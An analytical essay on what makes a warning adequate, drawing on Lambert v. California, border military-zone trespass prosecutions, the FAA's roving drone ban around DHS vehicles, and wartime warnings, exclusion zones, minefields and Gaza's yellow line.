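A warning can't protect someone who never learns of it. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering with the police. Virginia Lambert had a forgery conviction and had lived there for over seven years. The police arrested her on suspicion of another offense and found that she had never registered. She offered to prove that she hadn't known about the duty, but the trial court refused to hear her evidence, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

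The Supreme Court reversed Lambert's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Douglas accepted that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, but Lambert had only lived in the city, which would not prompt anyone to ask about a register. To convict her, the city had to show that she knew, or probably knew, about the duty to register.

Justice Frankfurter predicted in his dissent in *Lambert v. California* that the decision would become "a derelict on the waters of the law". He was largely right, since courts have seldom extended it. They rarely need to, because someone who buys hand grenades or opens a restaurant has good reason to check for rules. A painted line across a yard also gives some notice, since people know that yards have owners, but it doesn't warn of a shock.

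Probable knowledge is a sensible standard for signs. The owner should estimate how many of the people about to cross the line would know about the machine, given the routes they take and the time of day they come. If she only had to make an effort, she could post a sign beside a gate that nobody uses, while requiring her to prove that each visitor had read the sign would let a burglar make the notice inadequate by not looking at it.

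### Signs in the desert

American judges have recently had to decide what counts as knowing that open country is off limits. In April 2025 the federal government transferred a strip of land about 180 miles long on New Mexico's border with Mexico to the military, and the Army closed it to the public. Prosecutors then began charging people who crossed the border there with trespassing on military property as well as illegal entry. The government has since created more of these "National Defense Areas" in Texas, Arizona and California. The Texas Tribune (2026), in a joint investigation with ProPublica, counted at least 4,700 people who had faced such charges by March 2026.

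Border Patrol agents found Komiljon Toirov, a man from Uzbekistan, hiding in the brush in May 2025. The complaint against him mentioned signs in English and Spanish, neither of which he speaks. Chief Magistrate Judge Gregory Wormuth of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico dismissed the charges of trespassing on a military area in *Order Dismissing Charges* (2025). He agreed with the government that a man who knows he is crossing a border illegally knows he is doing something unlawful, even if he has never heard of the military regulation. But under the main statute, the man must also know the facts that make up the offence, including that he is entering the military area.

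The existence of some signs somewhere along 180 miles of often mountainous terrain did not show that Toirov knew. Wormuth listed the evidence that might have shown it: the signs' wording, size, height and spacing, how close Toirov came to one, whether he could understand the language, and whether there was enough light to read them.

The government's signs do badly on this list. The US attorney counted at least 199 of them near the New Mexico border, according to the News and Sentinel (2025). If they were evenly spaced along the strip, they would be about 4,800 feet apart, and roughly two in five people crossing at a random point would pass within 1,000 feet of one. But each sign is only 12 by 18 inches, and defence lawyers in a Texas case showed how hard it was to read one from about 10 feet. If 10 feet is the limit, about one person in 240 would pass close enough to read one. The real spacing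 must have been much less even. In 1,300 court records that gave a distance, The Texas Tribune found that most people had not come within 1,000 feet of a sign, and that agents arrested some of them more than 20 miles from the nearest one.

The Texas Tribune also counted at least nine judges, in New Mexico and West Texas, who ruled the charges legally insufficient. In about 60 per cent of the resolved cases, prosecutors dropped the trespass charges or judges dismissed them. A Texas jury acquitted a woman in June 2025 (*Woman Acquitted of Crossing into Military Border Zone Is Latest Legal Blow*, 2025). Later that month, however, a federal district judge in El Paso convicted Dario Javier Trejo-Burbano, an Ecuadorian who had waded into the zone from the Rio Grande (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Many other defendants in Texas pleaded guilty because fighting the charge could mean weeks or months in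 jail, so their convictions are poor evidence that the signs worked.

Prosecutors argue that knowingly crossing the border is enough. The US attorney for New Mexico made this argument in a May 2025 filing, and KSL's *US military zones on Mexico border sow legal confusion* reports that he applied it even to migrants who never saw a sign. But Katko also knew that he was trespassing, and that gave him no notice of the Brineys' shotgun. Even Alexander, who would let a machine gun clear a courthouse lawn, requires that the people on it know about the gun. The prosecutors' theory relies on his wrongful act principle without this notice requirement.

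They can find better support in *United States v Griffin*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that a man who knew the Capitol grounds were off limits to him on 6 January 2021 could be guilty of trespass without knowing that someone under Secret Service protection was inside. On this reasoning, a trespasser has to know that he may not be there but doesn't have to know why. An illegal border crosser also knows that he may not be there. This is a good reason to convict him of illegal entry, but it doesn't explain why he should answer for a second offence that he could have avoided only by crossing somewhere else, when nobody had told him where the zone was.

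The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which covers New Mexico, upheld Toirov's release in its *Order and Judgment* (2025) without deciding whether he had to know about the military area. The government then gave notice that it would appeal again.

Officials have found better ways to warn people. In South Texas, they have put written warnings on buoys in the Rio Grande and broadcast warnings in Spanish over loudspeakers that people in Mexico can hear. Border Patrol agents also ask the people they detain to sign a form acknowledging that they entered a zone without permission. In New Mexico, prosecutors have used these forms and earlier charges to help secure 20 guilty pleas from people who came back. A signed form is strong evidence that someone had notice before a second crossing, if they could read it.

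### Making sense to the people who come

A visitor can stand a yard from a sign and learn nothing from it. Toirov could have, and so could a small child, a blind man, or one of the many adults who successfully hide that they read poorly. Pictures help, but designers tend to overestimate how easily people understand them. In 1971 a poison centre in Pittsburgh replaced the skull and crossbones on its labels with a scowling green face, partly because children associated the skull with pirates.

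The owner can test whether people understand her sign. Under the American standard for safety symbols, ANSI Z535.3, designers show a symbol to at least 50 people and ask what it means. At least 85 per cent must get it right, and no more than 5 per cent may misunderstand it in a dangerous way, for example by thinking that a "no entry" symbol marks the way in. These people have to resemble those who will see the sign, so testing a yard sign only on colleagues doesn't show whether the children next door would understand it.

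Up to 15 per cent of people may not understand even a sign that passes a comprehension test. A buzzer or a low fence will warn some of them. The owner hasn't warned the rest, and showing that most people understood doesn't make up for that.

### The act, the place and the consequence

To use a warning, a person has to know what not to do, where not to do it, and what will happen if she does. A sign that reads only "Danger" leaves out all three. She may think it refers to a loose paving stone, watch her footing, and cross the line she was meant to stay behind.

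A warning can fail to make clear where it applies, even though a sign normally stands at the place it refers to. Reporters from ProPublica (2026) spent several days in November 2025 trying to find out where the National Defense Areas began. At a dirt lot in Sunland Park, New Mexico, a soldier told one of them that the lot was outside the zone. The next day, a Border Patrol agent told her it was inside. At another spot, in Texas, a soldier said he wasn't allowed to discuss the zone's exact location, and he shrugged when the reporters asked how they were supposed to know whether they were trespassing. In December, about eight months after the first prosecutions, the Army base responsible for the New Mexico zone published a map that did not include the lot.

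A warning should also state the consequence, because people reasonably take more care to avoid a broken leg than a fine. A sign that reads "Trespassers will be prosecuted" beside a machine that shocks them is therefore misleading as well as incomplete. If the owner can't predict exactly what the machine will do, she should name the worst thing it could realistically do.

A simple way to check all of this is to have a stranger read the sign, go indoors, draw the line on a plan of the yard, and describe what would happen if she crossed it.

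### True, and still true

Suppose the owner's machine broke in March and she left the sign up because it still keeps people out. Nobody gets a shock, but false warnings make true ones less effective. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which alarms interrupted people at a demanding task. Either 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were genuine, and about nine in ten participants responded to roughly that percentage of them. If three out of four "shock" signs on a street are bluffs, people are likely to risk ignoring the fourth.

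Simmons and Sutter (2009) found similar evidence outside the laboratory in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Areas with more false alarms may differ in other ways, though Simmons and Sutter controlled for many of them.

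The yard owner knows whether her machine is on, so she can keep her sign accurate, whereas a forecaster can't avoid false alarms without missing some tornadoes. If the owner turns up the voltage, moves the line or sells the machine, she should change the sign the same day, and someone should regularly check that the sign matches the machine.

### Time and a way out

A visitor who reads and believes a sign still needs time to act on it. Lambert would have had five days to register if she had known she had to, while PaintCam's camera allows five seconds to leave. A healthy adult walks a little over 20 feet in that time, and someone on crutches covers much less, so five seconds is too short to leave a deep garden. The owner should estimate how long the slowest person likely to be there would take to leave from the furthest point, then add the time needed to understand a recorded voice shouting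 in the dark.

The person warned must also have a safe way to avoid the harm without giving up too much. A notice that the lift is dangerous does little for a wheelchair user on the fifth floor, because her only alternative is to stay there.

In a field experiment published in 1987, Wogalter and colleagues put a sign on a door saying that it was broken and asking people to use another. Almost everyone obeyed when the other door was right beside it, but almost nobody did when it was 200 feet away. The sign gave both groups the same information, so the difference must have come from the effort of obeying.

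Most of us would say that the people who tried the broken door could reasonably have walked 200 feet, and that they would have had little to complain about if the door had pinched their fingers. Whether a detour is reasonable depends on what the owner may fairly ask of people, which isn't always what they are willing to do. But an owner who learns that nobody takes the detour also learns that her sign prevents few injuries, which gives her a reason to mend the door.

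### Too many warnings

California requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Because omitting a warning can lead to a lawsuit and posting an unnecessary one carries little risk, the signs have spread to car parks, hotels and coffee shops. Even if every sign is accurate, someone who passes twenty a day will probably not read the one on a leaking tank.

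People seem to tune out warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and kept falling after that. The drop was much smaller when the warning changed its appearance each time.

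In *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997) pooled the published experiments and concluded that they do. The effect depends heavily on how the warning appears. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people and tested the warnings that their web browsers displayed. Of those who saw a warning that interrupted them and required a decision, 79 per cent heeded it, while only one participant heeded a warning that people could ignore.

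*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest study of this kind, used data from more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they clicked through a third in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome. Part of the problem is that connection warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so ignoring them was usually reasonable.

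A high rate of disobedience doesn't prove that a warning was inadequate. If 70 per cent of people read a sign, understood it and decided to risk the shock, the owner warned them properly, whatever else she did wrong. If they walked past without noticing it, as most people do with online terms, she didn't. The number of people who crossed doesn't distinguish these cases, so she would learn more by stopping people a few yards beyond the sign and asking what they understood from it.

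### A no-fly zone that drove around

On 16 January 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, issued a notice that met some of these conditions and failed others completely. Notice 6/4375 banned drones from flying within 3,000 feet to the side of, or 1,000 feet above, the facilities and "mobile assets" of several federal departments, including the Department of Homeland Security, whose agents were then making mass immigration arrests in Minneapolis. The FAA had never before restricted flights around the department's land vehicles, according to the ACLU's *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026), and many of those vehicles are unmarked cars.

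The notice probably reached many pilots, because they know to check for restrictions and the FAA posted it on its website, but it was harder to understand. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026) includes a printout of the FAA's page, which consisted of four blocks of capital letters and legal citations, with no plain-language version. Pilots who worked through them would have learned that they faced criminal charges, fines and the loss of their licences, and that officials could seize or destroy a drone they deemed a credible threat.

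No pilot could find out where the ban applied. It covered a circle with a radius of 3,000 feet around each DHS car, an area of about one square mile. Minneapolis covers about 54 square miles, so if 40 DHS cars were scattered around the city at random, any given spot would have about an even chance of being inside at least one circle. The circles also moved with the cars. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 3,000 feet in 68 seconds, so a pilot hovering legally could be committing an offence a moment later without having touched the controls.

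The FAA's advice made this worse. According to DroneLife (2026), the agency told pilots to check its flight-planning app or website before flying, and to land as quickly and safely as possible if they believed they might be violating the notice. But the trade site DroneXL (2026) reported that the ban did not appear in the apps or on the FAA's map of restrictions. A pilot who followed the advice would see no restriction and conclude she could fly. She could then land in time only if she recognised an unmarked car from the air.

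The FAA's own officials called the notice ambiguous and wrote that "any flight carries the risk of inadvertent violation", according to messages that the photojournalist Robert Levine's lawyers filed in court. Savino (2026), in *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge*, also reports that the agency tightened its enforcement policy two days after issuing the notice. Staff then had to refer every known breach of a flight restriction for legal action rather than settle it more informally. Fines can reach $75,000 per violation, according to the FAA (2026).

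Levine, who had photographed Minneapolis from the air for decades, lived six blocks from where a federal agent had shot and killed Renee Good that month. He could be certain of obeying the notice only by not flying, so he grounded his drones. The ban stopped many flights that would never have come near a DHS car. The ACLU compares it to the "floating buffer zones" that the Supreme Court struck down in *Schenck v. Pro-Choice Network* (1997). Those zones required protesters outside abortion clinics to stay 15 feet away from people who were moving, but the protesters could at least see the people they had to avoid.

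Federal officers have good reasons to use unmarked cars, and the government can reasonably reply that publishing the position of every car would help attackers. Savino mentions US Marshals, who move dangerous prisoners, including cartel leaders, and have reason to fear drone attacks. But this shows only that the government can't give adequate notice of such a zone, not that it may punish people who enter one unknowingly. The government can still prosecute pilots who interfere on purpose, under laws that existed before the notice. And because the FAA requires drones to broadcast their location, officers near a drone could in principle give excellent notice by finding the pilot and telling her to leave.

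The ACLU suspects that the FAA wanted to stop people from filming immigration arrests. It argues the point strongly in a brief supporting Levine, but the FAA's conduct makes the suspicion plausible. The record of the FAA's decision is four pages long, including the notice and one email thread. An FAA official later said the notice was meant to protect the flying public by warning pilots away from the vehicles, then conceded that a milder notice served that aim better. Chief Justice Best similarly inferred the owner's purpose from the missing sign in *Bird v Holbrook*.

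Levine petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington on 16 March 2026 and asked it on 10 April to suspend the ban. Five days later the FAA replaced the ban with notice 6/2824, which advises pilots to avoid flying "in proximity" to the vehicles. The new notice sets no distance and threatens no prosecution, fine or loss of licence, though officials may still destroy drones they consider a credible threat, as DroneXL's *Minneapolis Drone Journalist Rob Levine Forces FAA To Pull No-Fly Zones* (2026) points out. Savino thinks the basic problem remains, because pilots still can't tell whether they are near a covered vehicle. That is true, but vagueness is much less objectionable in advice than in a criminal prohibition.

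*Levine v. FAA* is still pending. Levine withdrew his request for a suspension but kept the petition because he wants the court to rule that the ban was unlawful. The ACLU argues that the FAA can still penalise anyone who flew near a DHS vehicle between 16 January and 15 April, and that it could reimpose the ban at any time. When the ACLU filed its brief on 4 September, the court had not scheduled oral argument. Later that month, in *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction*, Cope (2026) was still urging the court to strike down the ban.

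### A strip that stays put

Moving no-fly zones can give fair notice. The FAA has long kept drones away from naval ships, which Savino notes are large, easy to see and confined to water. DroneXL (2026) contrasts the DHS ban with the fixed restrictions for the 2026 Super Bowl, which had clear boundaries around the stadium and downtown San Francisco, and specific dates and times.

On 16 October 2026 the government banned unauthorised drone flights up to 400 feet above the ground within one nautical mile north of the entire Mexican border (Wilkinson, 2026, *DOT sets up no-drone zone along southern border*). The strip is about 6,076 feet wide, twice the radius of the zone around a DHS car, and the threat attached to it is at least as alarming. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that soldiers with equipment including directed-energy weapons, which disable a target with a beam, would shoot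 down "any cartel drone".

Yet the border strip gives pilots far better notice, because the border doesn't move. A pilot with a map can check the night before whether her field lies within a nautical mile of it, and if it does, she can drive a mile north and fly there instead.

The strip is weaker on timing and consequences. It took effect the day the agencies announced it, and according to *DHS, DOT and Department of War Impose Drone Flight Restriction* (2026), their announcement referred to the FAA's formal notice as still to come. A farmer who flew a drone that morning to check her irrigation could have broken a rule that nobody had yet published in full. Hegseth's threat is aimed at cartel drones, but hers may look the same from the ground. The agencies could easily have waited a week and stated plainly what happens to drones that don't belong to a cartel.

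## Warnings in war: evacuation orders, exclusion zones and marked lines

A family that misses a warning in a war may be killed, while a pilot who misses the notice about the border strip may lose her drone. Lawyers have argued about warnings of attack for more than a century, but they agree, more than philosophers do about the guarded yard, that a warning does not make a civilian a lawful target.

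### The duty to warn

An army planning an attack normally has to warn the civilians it may hurt. Article 57(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires "effective advance warning" "unless circumstances do not permit". Israel never joined this treaty and the United States never ratified it, but lawyers widely regard the duty as customary law, which binds every army. *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law* (Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, 2011) traces the duty to the Union army's code in the American Civil War. The code instructed commanders to announce a bombardment when they could, so that women and children could leave, but accepted that "surprise may be a necessity".

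Pnina Sharvit Baruch, a retired colonel in the Israel Defense Forces, and Noam Neuman, a lieutenant colonel when they wrote the article, look at the duty to warn from the commander's side. They find four reasons that can justify attacking without warning. A warning might wreck the mission, endanger the attacking troops, take time they don't have, or be impossible to deliver. In July 2006, for example, Israel bombed Hezbollah's long-range rockets without warning because Hezbollah could have moved them. Soldiers under fire needn't warn anyone before shooting back. In their view, a commander may not skip a warning just because surprise would be convenient. The warning must seriously compromise the mission, though a smaller risk to his troops may be enough.

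Janina Dill, a scholar of international relations at Oxford, objected in 2014 to commentators who praised Israel for warning people in Gaza as if it were doing them a favour. She reads the treaty article on warnings as "warn unless impossible", so a commander who gives no warning has to explain why.

The UN mission that investigated Israel's 2008–9 operation in Gaza, led by the judge Richard Goldstone, proposed a stricter test. Commanders would weigh the advantage of surprise against the extra harm it does to civilians. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman agree with the law professor Michael Schmitt that this is unnecessary, because a commander already has to weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of the whole attack.

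The two tests can give different answers, though. Suppose an arms depot is so important that twelve civilian deaths would not be excessive, and that a warning would save eleven of those people but let the enemy remove a fifth of the weapons. The attack as a whole would be proportionate even without a warning. Under the Goldstone test, the commander would have to ask whether a fifth of the weapons is worth eleven lives. Without that test, the answer depends on whether losing those weapons "seriously compromises" the mission, a vague standard.

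### Civilians who stay

Some people stay after a warning, perhaps because they are ill, have no transport, are caring for someone who can't be moved, or don't believe the warning. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman call it "incontrovertible" that these people are still civilians. An attack after a warning must therefore pass the same two tests as an attack without one.

Under the principle of distinction, an army may aim only at fighters and military objectives, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Warning the residents of a block of flats by phone doesn't make the building a military objective. Under the principle of proportionality, the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage he expects, and he must give full weight to harm to civilians who ignored the warning.

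A warning can still affect the second test by getting people out. If forty people live above an arms depot and thirty-five leave, the commander has five civilians to count instead of forty, and an attack that would have been unlawful may now be lawful. If nobody leaves, all forty still count, however good the warning was. The commander therefore has to find out how many people left. Under article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive.

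Dill thought the Israeli air strikes that followed warnings in 2014 pointed to a misunderstanding of a warning's legal effect. In her view, a warning has no legal implications for the attack. That is right about people's status, which a warning does not change. It is too strong if it means that warnings make no difference, because a commander must consider how many people have left. He may be tempted to consider only how many leaflets he dropped.

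Sharvit Baruch and Neuman write that when civilians evacuate an area after a warning, most of those remaining are fighters, which gives the attacker more freedom. This is often false, for the same reason that most people who enter a yard despite a good warning sign never understood it. If a district has 10,000 civilians and 200 fighters, and 95 per cent of the civilians leave while every fighter stays, 500 civilians remain, outnumbering the fighters five to two. Fighters become the majority only after more than 98 per cent of the civilians have left.

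The rule about people who stay also makes moral sense. Alexander would allow a machine to harm people who had notice, but only if they had no right to do what they were doing. Someone who stays in her own home is doing nothing wrong, so even on his harsh theory the warning doesn't count against her. A crowd that gathers on a roof to protect what is underneath is a difficult case. Lawyers disagree about whether such people are taking a direct part in the fighting.

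### What makes a warning effective

Sharvit Baruch and Neuman assess a warning by its timing, recipients, content and method of delivery. They judge it by what the commander could have known when giving it, so a warning that failed may still have been legally effective.

A warning can come too early as well as too late. NATO bombed the Serbian state broadcaster's building in Belgrade in April 1999, apparently eleven days after Yugoslav officials had received a warning. Staff had left the building but returned because they thought the danger had passed.

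Armies used to warn the enemy's authorities. Now they usually warn civilians directly, and warning officials is enough only if the officials can pass the warning on in time. How many people need to be warned depends on the weapon. An attacker using a small, accurate bomb may not have to warn the next street, while heavy bombing could require a warning to a whole district.

The sharpest disagreement is about what a warning must say. The Goldstone mission thought that it must clearly tell people what to do and, as far as possible, where to find safety. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman reply that no military manual requires this, that the defending side is mainly responsible for its own civilians, and that an attacker seldom knows which roads and shelters are usable. They accept that some instructions may be necessary if people could not otherwise work out how to protect themselves. This exception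 is broad, because telling people to leave a district when they have no safe road out is much like posting a notice on Lord Denning's rotten footbridge when there is no other bridge.

Armies use leaflets, broadcasts, phone calls and sometimes explosives to warn civilians. American-led forces had dropped 31.8 million leaflets on Iraq by the end of April 2003, although many were propaganda against Saddam Hussein. Israel has fired small munitions at the roofs of buildings whose occupants had not responded to calls, a practice called "roof-knocking". The Goldstone mission said that an attack can't be a warning. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman answer that the munition is aimed at a lawful military target and is meant to save the people inside. That may show that the army isn't attacking civilians, but a family hearing a bang overhead may still not understand that they have a few minutes to leave. An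 independent mission on the 2008 war in Georgia found that smoke grenades fired before shelling were not an effective warning.

Even when a warning is very good, the choice of target can still be challenged. In May 2021 Israel warned people by several means before destroying the Al Jalaa Tower in Gaza. The Lieber Institute's *Warnings as a Precautionary Measure* (2021), written by a British Army lawyer, reports the IDF's claim that the warning even gave Hamas and Islamic Jihad time to remove equipment, and concludes that the warning was effective if the IDF's account is correct. That seems fair, but if the tower was not a military objective, an effective warning would not have justified destroying it.

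### Warnings that are threats

Like the yard sign, an evacuation notice is both a warning and a threat. Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, so frightening language alone doesn't breach it. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman say that a warning should be forceful so that people understand the danger, and that intention separates a lawful warning from an unlawful threat.

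One practical way to identify an army's intention in issuing a notice is to ask what it would count as success. A genuine warning has worked perfectly if everyone leaves and the army bombs an empty depot. If the army has nothing to attack and wants only to make people panic or flee, the notice is not a warning. An army also may not issue false warnings to move civilians about, partly because people will then ignore the true ones.

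In the Lieber Institute's *Warnings in Contemporary Conflict* (2026), Sara Benabbass and Marten Zwanenburg list circumstances from which a court might infer an intention to terrorise. One is that the army knew people had no realistic way to act on the warning. Another is that the wording suggested harm was inevitable, or that anyone who stayed would lose their legal protection. The claim about losing protection is legally wrong and frightens people.

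Benabbass and Zwanenburg's main case is Lebanon. On 1 October 2024 the IDF told residents of more than 25 southern villages to move north of the Awali River at once. In May 2026 it declared whole zones south of the Zahrani River to be combat areas. Israel says these are advance warnings meant to protect civilians, not evacuation orders, because it neither forces people out nor governs them. Benabbass and Zwanenburg think that the wider and vaguer such notices become, the harder they are to tell from threats, especially when cars are scarce, roads are damaged and people have nowhere to stay. They don't conclude that Israel intended to spread terror. The size of an area is weak evidence of that by itself, because an army about to fight across a whole region has good reason to warn everyone in it.

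### Zones at sea

Some warnings apply to a place for weeks or years. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in which its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships. On 1 May its embassy in Washington warned travellers in a newspaper notice that they entered the zone on British ships at their own risk. Six days later a submarine torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people. The American government told Germany that warning people of an unlawful act does not justify or excuse the act, or reduce anyone's responsibility for it.

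In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning inside declared zones. It did not base his sentence on this, because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of experts published in 1994, accepts that a country at war may exceptionally declare an exclusion zone. The same law applies inside the zone as outside it. The zone may be no larger and last no longer than military necessity strictly requires. The country must publish the zone's start, duration, location, extent and restrictions, and must leave neutral ships safe passage where the zone would seriously obstruct access to neutral ports. A warship's captain may be more suspicious of a ship that enters after this notice, but must still decide whether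 it is a lawful target.

The Falklands War also shows that an exclusion zone does not determine who may lawfully be attacked. Britain had declared a zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands, and on 2 May 1982 a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside it, killing 323 men. Most naval lawyers think the cruiser, as an enemy warship, was a lawful target wherever it was, though many people thought the attack was unfair. Britain had also said in April that it might act against threatening ships outside the zone. An ordinary neutral fishing boat would not have been a lawful target even inside the zone.

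### Fenced minefields

A landmine, like a spring gun, is set off by the person it harms. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets out what an army must do to protect people who may walk into a minefield.

Anti-personnel mines laid by hand that don't destroy or deactivate themselves must lie within a marked perimeter. Soldiers must monitor it, and a fence or other means must effectively keep civilians out. The marks have to be durable and visible to someone about to enter. The Protocol's technical annex describes triangular or square signs in red or orange, with a yellow reflecting border and the word "mine" in a language that local people use. The signs must stand close enough together for a civilian approaching from any direction to see one, a requirement that the government's signs in the New Mexico desert would not have met.

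An army therefore can't rely on a sign alone, as the garden owner in *Bird v Holbrook* might have done if he had posted one. It must also fence and patrol the area, and clear the mines before abandoning it unless another country's forces take over these duties. The drafters presumably knew that a child may not read the word "mine" and that a farmer may need his field badly enough to risk entering it. Most countries have since joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

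### A warning the pilots could not see

Civil aircraft get the strongest protection. On 1 September 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 strayed into Soviet airspace. A Soviet fighter pilot fired warning bursts from his cannon and then shot the plane down, killing all 269 people aboard. He later said that he had not radioed the crew, and that his shells were armour-piercing rounds rather than tracers, which leave a visible streak. The airline's pilots probably never saw them in the dark. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman argue that warning shots from the air needn't be tracer fire, since ordinary rounds can also make people take cover. That may be true for people on the ground, who can hear the rounds strike.

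The following year countries agreed to add article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under this article, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board when they intercept one. Civil aircraft must obey an order to land, but the article doesn't let a state shoot if the pilot disobeys. States keep their rights under the UN Charter, including the right to defend themselves against an armed attack, but then the attack would justify firing, not the ignored warning. The plainest reason for this rule is that the passengers could not have heard the warning or obeyed it.

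### The yellow line in Gaza

Under the ceasefire that the United States brokered between Israel and Hamas in October 2025, Israeli troops hold the part of Gaza behind a boundary known as the yellow line. Gower (2026), in *Explained* for the British broadcaster Channel 4, describes large concrete blocks, spray-painted yellow, that mark the line through the rubble. People who cross it risk being shot. The line cuts many people off from their homes and from the bodies of relatives still under the ruins.

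The line has moved deeper into Gaza. In July 2026 residents and Hamas officials said that Israel had pushed forward the blocks that mark it in at least five places, according to Reuters' *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (2026). One man in Gaza City said he was leaving a shelter for the seventh or eighth time in the war. Gower puts the share of Gaza under Israeli control at 64 per cent by September, up from 53 per cent, an advance of roughly 40 square kilometres in a territory of about 365. More than two million people live in the remainder, at a density of over 15,000 per square kilometre.

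Wissam Arhaim, one of the people Gower's team interviewed, said the line was about two kilometres away when he moved to his shelter. By September Israeli forces were within 240 metres. He says they have shot him twice near the line, once in the kidney and once in the leg. The IDF denied to Channel 4 that its soldiers knowingly shoot at harmless civilians.

What soldiers do when someone crosses the line is disputed. Green Shaulov (2026), in *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*, quotes an officer who said his battalion commander used to tell troops that any adult who crossed was subject to "shoot to kill". Several officers said the commander of the Gaza Division had recently replaced this with an arrest procedure that allows, at most, a shot at the knees. They said he explained that the change followed incidents that drew criticism, including the shooting of a man on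 crutches and the killing of two aid truck drivers. Some officers objected that Hamas would see the change as weakness.

The IDF denied that its rules had changed and said it had only clarified procedures after incidents it considered problematic. It said soldiers may and must remove any threat while avoiding harm to uninvolved civilians as far as possible.

If the officers are right about the earlier instruction, it was unlawful on its face. It treated crossing the line as sufficient grounds for killing someone, and crossing a line is neither fighting nor proof of being a fighter. The officers acknowledged that people approach or cross every day and that not all of them are involved in hostilities. The rule the IDF describes depends on whether a person is a threat, which is much closer to the right test. Its public statements sometimes mention both the crossing and the threat. In October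 2026 it said that troops had killed a "terrorist" in southern Gaza who had crossed the line and posed an immediate threat, according to Israel National News' *IDF* (2026). Only the immediate threat, or evidence that he was a fighter, could justify killing him.

Israeli troops face danger there. Israel National News' *Ceasefire violation* (2026) reports the army's statement that someone fired on its soldiers near the line on 30 November, injuring none of them. Some officers believe that Hamas sends civilians across to see how troops react. If so, soldiers have reason to be careful about who is approaching, but a civilian whom Hamas sends across is its victim and keeps her protection.

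Israel also warns people in words. On 12 August 2026 COGAT, the Israeli defence body that handles civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, posted a message in Arabic on Facebook saying that it was "absolutely forbidden to approach the Yellow Line" and accusing Hamas of deliberately pushing people towards it (Kempinski 2026, *COGAT's unusual warning to Gazans*). COGAT added that it could not guarantee the safety of anyone who disobeyed.

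The last sentence sounds like the hiker's warning about the cliff, but the danger comes largely from the army that issued the warning. The message also forbids people to approach the line without giving a distance. Someone whose tent is 240 metres from the blocks can't tell whether she is already disobeying, and like the drone pilots in Minneapolis, she may break the rule without moving. The blocks give much better notice than the message, at least in daylight and as long as nobody moves them.

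Deaths at the line are hard to separate from the rest. In a 3 December report on what it calls continued ceasefire violations, the Turkish news agency Anadolu says the Israeli army has killed at least 1,735 Palestinians, a figure that isn't limited to people who crossed or approached the line. Health officials and medics said Israeli airstrikes killed at least four people on 1 December, one of them in the Nuseirat refugee camp in central Gaza (al-Mughrabi, 2026, *Israeli fire kills four in Gaza despite deal to send in foreign*).

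### Guns that guard a line

Soldiers still fire the shots at the yellow line, but machines can also guard a line. South Korea has tested a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, on its border with the North. It can detect someone approaching, challenge them over a loudspeaker and fire a machine gun. South Korean officials have said that a soldier has to approve the shot, although reports have long suggested that the gun can also work automatically. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, has sold a larger gun to customers in the Middle East. It was first built to fire by itself, but customers wanted a safeguard, so its designers added a password that an operator must enter. Israel has for years had guns along the Gaza fence that soldiers fire from a control room.

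When a person approves each shot, these guns don't inflict automated harm in the sense used here. The approval protects people only if the operator can see enough to tell a fighter from a shepherd and has time to look. In 2003 the crew of an American missile battery had a minute to decide and trusted the system. When armies let weapons fire without approval, the targets are mostly objects, such as missiles flying at a warship. A missile has no interests to set back, so the problem in those cases is mistaken identity.

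An automated gun's spoken challenge is easier to justify at a border than in a crowded city. Hardly anyone lives in the zone between the two Koreas, so a person walking across it at night is unusual. He may still be a defector who wants to surrender but doesn't know the password and can't hear the loudspeaker properly. At the yellow line, the same gun would challenge people every day as they looked for firewood or their own belongings.

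### What the 2026 talks would require

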